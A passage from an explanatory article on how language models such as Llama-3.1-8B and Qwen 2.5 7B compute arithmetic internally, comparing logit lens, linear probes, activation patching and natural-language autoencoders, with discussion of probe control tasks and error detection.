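The results for weekdays were less consistent. The patches worked best when Monday counted as 5, but in a separate test, where the researchers set the sum by changing its position on the circles, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. These numberings may agree more than they appear to, because the second test used only periods 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish 0 to 6 from 10 to 16. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12, the same order as counting from Saturday as 0. That doesn't explain why the model would start with Monday as 5.

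### How much the circles explain

The strongest evidence that the circles matter in all four tasks comes from a test that set the sum directly. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles in plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers in the other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 7, so moving the activation to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, these interventions raised the probability of the intended answer in every task, though the probes had not been trained on months, weekdays or hours.

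But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. A change that large could override parts of the model that would normally counteract it. The experiment therefore shows that the model can read an answer from these positions, but not that they are strong enough to determine one at their natural size. The change also worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The researchers conclude that the circles at layer 18 don't fully override the later computation.

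A follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), raises a similar doubt. Todd, Haklay and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to put the starting month and the number to add closer to their ideal positions on the circles. Although the training gave no feedback on the model's answers, accuracy on months questions, now with up to 95 months to add, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the correct answers reached 71.9%.

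Better circles alone can't explain this improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved positions into the original model, its accuracy was 37.3%, almost the same as before. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain, so the training must have changed something else that affects accuracy. This fits the finding that the original model often had the right total already, since more precise inputs wouldn't help much if the model's difficulty was turning the total into a month.

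### A number before a month

In the months questions, the addition produces 14, which isn't one of the twelve possible answers, and the model only later converts it into a month. This doesn't fit a simple two-stage account in which the model first determines the kind of answer and then selects one answer of that kind. Someone who looked for the result at layer 18 by tracking the probabilities of the month names could miss it.

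The model may still have recognised well before layer 18 that it needed a month, and stored this information in a part of the vector that the patches didn't touch. The prompt that received the patch must have supplied this information, because the same total came out as "14" after a sum and as "February" after a months question. Gupta and colleagues' results for other tasks suggest that the month names should rise as a group in the first half of the network. Adding up the probabilities of all twelve names at each layer would show whether they do.

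The patches support the narrower conclusion that the addition doesn't depend on the kind of answer. Largely the same neurons compute the total whether the answer is a month, a weekday, a time or a plain number. The kind of answer must be available by the time the model converts the total, but it could become available after the addition.

The shared neurons also show why identifying the task is different from identifying the operation. "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August" are different tasks with different kinds of answers, but both require addition. A probe at the last token could therefore distinguish month questions from plain sums perfectly without detecting anything about the operation.

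Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that require addition, so their experiments don't show what makes the 28 neurons add. Questions such as "What month is six months before August?" would change only the operation and keep the same kind of answer. If the same neurons then produced 2 (8 − 6) instead of 14 (8 + 6), researchers could look for the part of the neurons' input that changes between "after" and "before". The model might instead use partly different neurons for subtraction, as Nikankin and colleagues found when they compared the two operations in plain arithmetic.

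## The delay between computing an answer and predicting it

The neurons that add 6 and 8 are in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about a dozen layers before the model predicts a token. With the logit lens, the correct number usually appears only in the last third of the network. At least part of the "late answer" therefore comes from the lens. Using a probe instead can cause the opposite error, because a probe can find an answer that the model has yet to compute.

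### Nine layers between the probe and the lens

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan applied both methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 66+75 = ". The model gets 99.8% of three-digit additions right. It has a single token for each number up to 999, so it predicts the answer in one step.

The probe for the sum had to tell ten neighbouring results apart, such as 500 to 509, so an estimate of the rough size was no help. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing until layer 8, crept upwards, climbed steeply between layers 16 and 19, and then stayed close to 100%. Under the logit lens, the correct number first became the top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29. Yan's counts for 1,000 sums put the halfway point at layer 28, nine layers after the probe levelled off. (The preprint gives other figures for the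 most common layer, and so does one passage of the published text, so the range is more reliable than the peak.)

The probe improves steeply just as the operands reach the last token. In Llama-3 8B, the heads that bring them there are in layers 15 and 16 counting from 0, which are layers 16 and 17 in Yan's count. So the probe may be reading a sum that the model has computed, or it may be adding the operands itself.

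Another of Yan's probes, for "formula structure", peaks earlier, at about layer 10 for two-digit sums and layer 14 for four-digit ones. Yan takes this as the stage where the model identifies the type of expression. The three types were a + b, b + a and a + a, where a is the larger number, as in 45 + 23, 23 + 45 and 66 + 66. The probe shows that the last token has information about which operand is larger, or whether they are equal, several layers before the heads that the model mainly relies on for its operands. It can't show that the model has identified the operation, because all three types are additions.

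The estimate of when the model computes the answer also depends on the probe. The accuracy of Yan's probes for the separate digits of the sum levels off only after layer 28, although the probe for the whole sum could distinguish 500 from 509 by layer 19. Yan attributes the digits to a later stage, in which the model turns the result into a more abstract number. But the probe for the whole sum used 4,000 problems with only ten different results, while the digit probes used 1,000 problems spread over the three-digit numbers, so the digit probes may have needed a clearer signal.

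### How the lens dates an answer too late

Suppose a layer has computed 442 and stores it along a direction u. The vector is then h = u + r, where r is everything else. Leaving out normalisation, the lens gives 442 the score

w(442) · h = w(442) · u + w(442) · r

where w(442) is the row of the unembedding matrix for that token. If u is at right angles to w(442), the first term is zero, and the score is the same as if the model had never done the sum. The score rises only when later layers rewrite the answer in the direction of w(442), so the lens is late by as many layers as the rewriting takes.

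This rewriting can be part of the computation. In GPT-J, for example, the MLPs from layer 19 to 27 turn the sum's position on several circles into scores for number tokens. The lens correctly shows that these layers don't predict the answer yet. If the lens lagged by the same fraction of the depth in GPT-NeoX-20B, the model would have computed the numbers that emerge at layers 35 to 40 in large additions about 12 layers earlier. However, one model's lag is only a rough guide to another's.

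The lens may miss answers outside arithmetic too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. Over 8,864 steps of written reasoning, the methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. In the other 24.4%, only Patchscopes detected the answer. The study concludes that the lens is conservative. However, Patchscopes runs the activation through more of the model's layers, which could finish an incomplete calculation, so some of the 24.4% may be answers the model had not yet reached when the researchers took the activation.

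### How a probe dates an answer too early

Now suppose a layer has added nothing and only stores the operands, along two perpendicular directions p and q of length 1:

h = 306p + 136q + r

A probe with the weights p + q then gives

(p + q) · h = 306 + 136 = 442

as long as r has no component along p or q. A researcher would then date the answer to the layer where the operands arrived.

Changing the sign exposes this error. For "306 − 136 =", the same probe would still give 442, whereas a layer that had done the subtraction would contain 170. Yan ran a version of this test with a probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums. Its accuracy peaked near 90% on subtractions and near 80% on multiplications, whereas a probe that added the operands would usually fail on both. But the digit probes work best in late layers, so this result provides little evidence about layer 19. The evidence for an answer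 around that layer comes more from Naganna and colleagues' probes, which covered four operations at once, and from the addition neurons in layer 18.

Another safeguard is to test the model on a calculation that a linear probe can't do itself. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables. On problems of the form a + b × c, a linear probe could read the answer at layer 5, while the logit lens converged on it at around layer 8. A linear probe can't multiply b by c if the layer only stores them separately, so the model had probably done at least the multiplication by layer 5.

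### Multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B

Experiments on multiplication in Qwen 2.5 7B in 2026 show both errors in one model. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so for 7 × 24 it predicts 1, then 6, then 8. Researchers patched a different answer into the vectors at the equals sign and at the digits already written, using three kinds of replacement:

- the vectors from a single problem with the other answer
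- the average vectors over problems with that answer
- for each digit, the average vector over problems with that digit in that place.

At layer 20 of 28, the patches hardly ever made the model give the new answer. Their effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24, where the logit lens had barely started to show the answer.

A vector from a single problem may contain that problem's operands, from which later layers could compute the new answer, but an average over many problems that share one digit contains little about any particular pair of operands. Because all three kinds of patch took effect over the same few layers, the vectors probably contain the answer itself by layer 24. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues and of Shan for the same model.

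A linear probe suggests that the answer forms at an earlier layer. At layer 20, the probe predicted the output digit correctly in 50.8% of cases, and the right digit was among its top three guesses in 90%. But its confidence was about the same at layer 5, where the model is unlikely to have multiplied anything. By then, attention had probably brought some information about the operands to the token, which the probe could use to guess the digit.

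This kind of guessing does better than chance on multiplication. If the operands' last digits are all equally common, 27 of the 100 possible pairs give a product that ends in 0, so always guessing 0 gets 27% of the final digits right. Someone who knew only whether each operand is even and whether it is divisible by 5 could get 52% right. These figures aren't directly comparable to the probe's 50.8%, which also covers the earlier digits of the answer, but they show how accurate a probe could be even if the activations didn't contain the product.

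### Reading layer 20 as text

The probe was a follow-up to an attempt to read the same layer in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method. It uses two further copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

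‖h − reconstruction from the description of h‖²

This formula rewards a description only for being useful to the reconstructor, not for being true. The researchers found that the descriptions often contain false details, although their general themes are more reliable.

The public version for Qwen, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reads layer 20. For 7 × 24, its descriptions mentioned other multiplications: 9 × 12 = 108 before the model wrote the 1, 2 × 8 = 16 before the 6, and 12 × 14 = 168 before the 8. Each stated result has the digit the model was about to write in the correct position, counting from the left. This held in 90.5% of cases across all the problems tested, compared with about 15% when the descriptions were shuffled between problems.

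To test this apparently strong evidence that layer 20 contains the answer, the experimenter replaced every 6 in a description with a 7, used the reconstructor to turn the edited text into a vector, and inserted that vector into the model. If the description captured what the model was about to use, the model should have written 7. Such edits produced the intended digit only about 5% of the time. Pushing the activation harder in the edited direction usually broke the model's output before the new digit appeared.

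The failure doesn't prove that the descriptions were wrong. The patching results suggest that even a genuine answer vector would have had little effect at layer 20. The reconstructor may also be too inaccurate, since on a different set of mathematics problems its vectors for the last token were further from the originals than the layer's average vector was. But without a successful edit, the descriptions can't show that the model has computed the digit by layer 20. The verbalizer is itself a language model that can multiply small numbers, so it may finish a calculation that the first 20 layers only started.

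In 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the verbalizer's description contained that wrong digit 88 times and the correct one only once. This is evidence against the idea that the verbalizer simply solves the problem itself. Either it depends on something in the activation, or it makes the same mistakes as Qwen, which is possible because it started as a copy of Qwen.

Editing descriptions worked better for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who changed the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time. They also found a case where the delay between computing an answer and writing it spanned many tokens as well as many layers. They asked the model to use a tool for a problem whose answer is 491 and rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and later looked back at that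 result. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output, also showed a feature for "ends with 91" active while the model read the question.

### Controls for the probe

The usual check on a probe is a control task, in which a second probe has to memorise random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and defined

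selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its success is much weaker evidence about the vectors. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. In ELMo, an older language model, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points).

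For sums, the most important mistake is to credit the model with addition that the probe did itself. Random labels don't catch this, because a probe that adds the operands hasn't memorised anything, so it would do badly on random labels and look selective. A better control would be to probe for another calculation with the same operands, such as a + 2b in prompts that ask for a + b, since the model doesn't need a + 2b to answer. If a probe found a + 2b as easily as a + b at some layer, its success with a + b would not show whether the model had added the operands.

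*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To account for this shortcut, the control shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

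Researchers also disagree about the standard control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control rewards pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to a real language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control ranked one probe as the least selective, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite.

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in one model's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on ordinary sentences. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing a property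 from the vectors and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Removing a sum this way could show whether the model needs it at a given layer, unless later layers compute it again.

### What the tuned lens and patching can add

The tuned lens corrects for the difference in coordinates. It is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true answer, so training doesn't reward it for predicting the answer better than the model does. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions that most affect the tuned lens tend to affect the model's output, so the lens relies at least partly on information the model uses.

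The layer at which the tuned lens first finds an arithmetic answer still depends on the text used to train the lens. Ordinary text contains few sums, so the correction may never learn how a middle layer stores their results, and the lens would again find the answer later than the model computes it. If researchers trained the correction on sums instead, it would have to predict the sum to match the model's final output. The correction A·h + b is linear, like the probe in the example above, and could learn to combine the operands itself. In that case, the lens would find the answer before the model had computed it.

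Patching avoids this because the model's own layers have to read the vector. But it can date an answer too early if the vector contains the operands and later layers do the calculation, or too late if attention brings in the original operands again and later layers overwrite the patched answer. Such overwriting could partly explain the weak effect at layer 20 of Qwen, so that effect doesn't rule out that some of the answer was already there. Replacing the operands and the answer separately, with averages like those in the Qwen experiments, would narrow the range of layers where the answer could have formed.

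### Answers that never reach the output

A model sometimes gets an answer wrong even though information about the right answer can be read from its internal activations. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested eight models, before any instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), on subtractions with negative results. For 36 − 98, such a model might write 62 instead of −62. OLMo-2-13B answered 3.7% of these problems correctly, but 95.6% of its answers were correct if the sign is ignored. Linear probes on the final layer of three other models predicted whether the result should be negative with over 99% accuracy.

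Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models represent the sign but fail to output it. The probes are weak evidence for this because the sign depends only on which operand is larger. If the final layer still stores both operands, a linear probe can itself compute the sign by subtracting one from the other. The researchers also probed only the last layer, so they can't tell when the information appeared. Instruction-tuned versions of the eight models scored between 88% and 100%. They may have learned to output a sign that the original models already represented, but at least the OLMo-2 models had also seen subtractions with negative results during instruction tuning.

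These errors create a further problem for number-token mass. The correct first token of −62 is a minus sign, which isn't a number token, so for this answer a high number-token mass at the end of the network would be a sign that the model is about to make a mistake.

A late layer can also suppress a correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens on letter-counting problems to track where this happens to the correct count. The first layer where an answer ranks top can therefore be misleading if researchers don't check whether the answer stays top-ranked in later layers.

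Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model that writes numbers digit by digit. They trained one probe to read the first digit the model was about to write and another to read the first digit of the true sum. In late layers, the better types of probe were right more than 90% of the time for both digits. The model's first digit was wrong in half of the problems, so the second probe must have found the true digit in at least 80% of those problems, even if it made no errors on the other half.

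To check whether the probes were doing the addition, the researchers looked at layer 5. Other probes could read the operands' digits there with 88% to 100% accuracy, but none could reliably read the sum until much later layers. The researchers conclude that the probes don't do the addition and probably refine partial, noisy information about the result instead. The check is useful but incomplete, because each probe had only about 560 training problems, perhaps too few to learn addition from the way layer 5 stores the operands. Later layers may also store the operands in a form that is easier to add.

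If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake, so comparing them can detect errors. Such detectors were over 90% accurate. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising difficult sums, such as those close to a multiple of 100, since a detector trained directly on right and wrong answers doesn't need to determine the true digit. Without further training, the detectors were still about 85% accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems. Sun and colleagues prompted the model to redo each step that the best detector flagged. The most successful prompts corrected only 11.8% of the 178 real errors among those steps.
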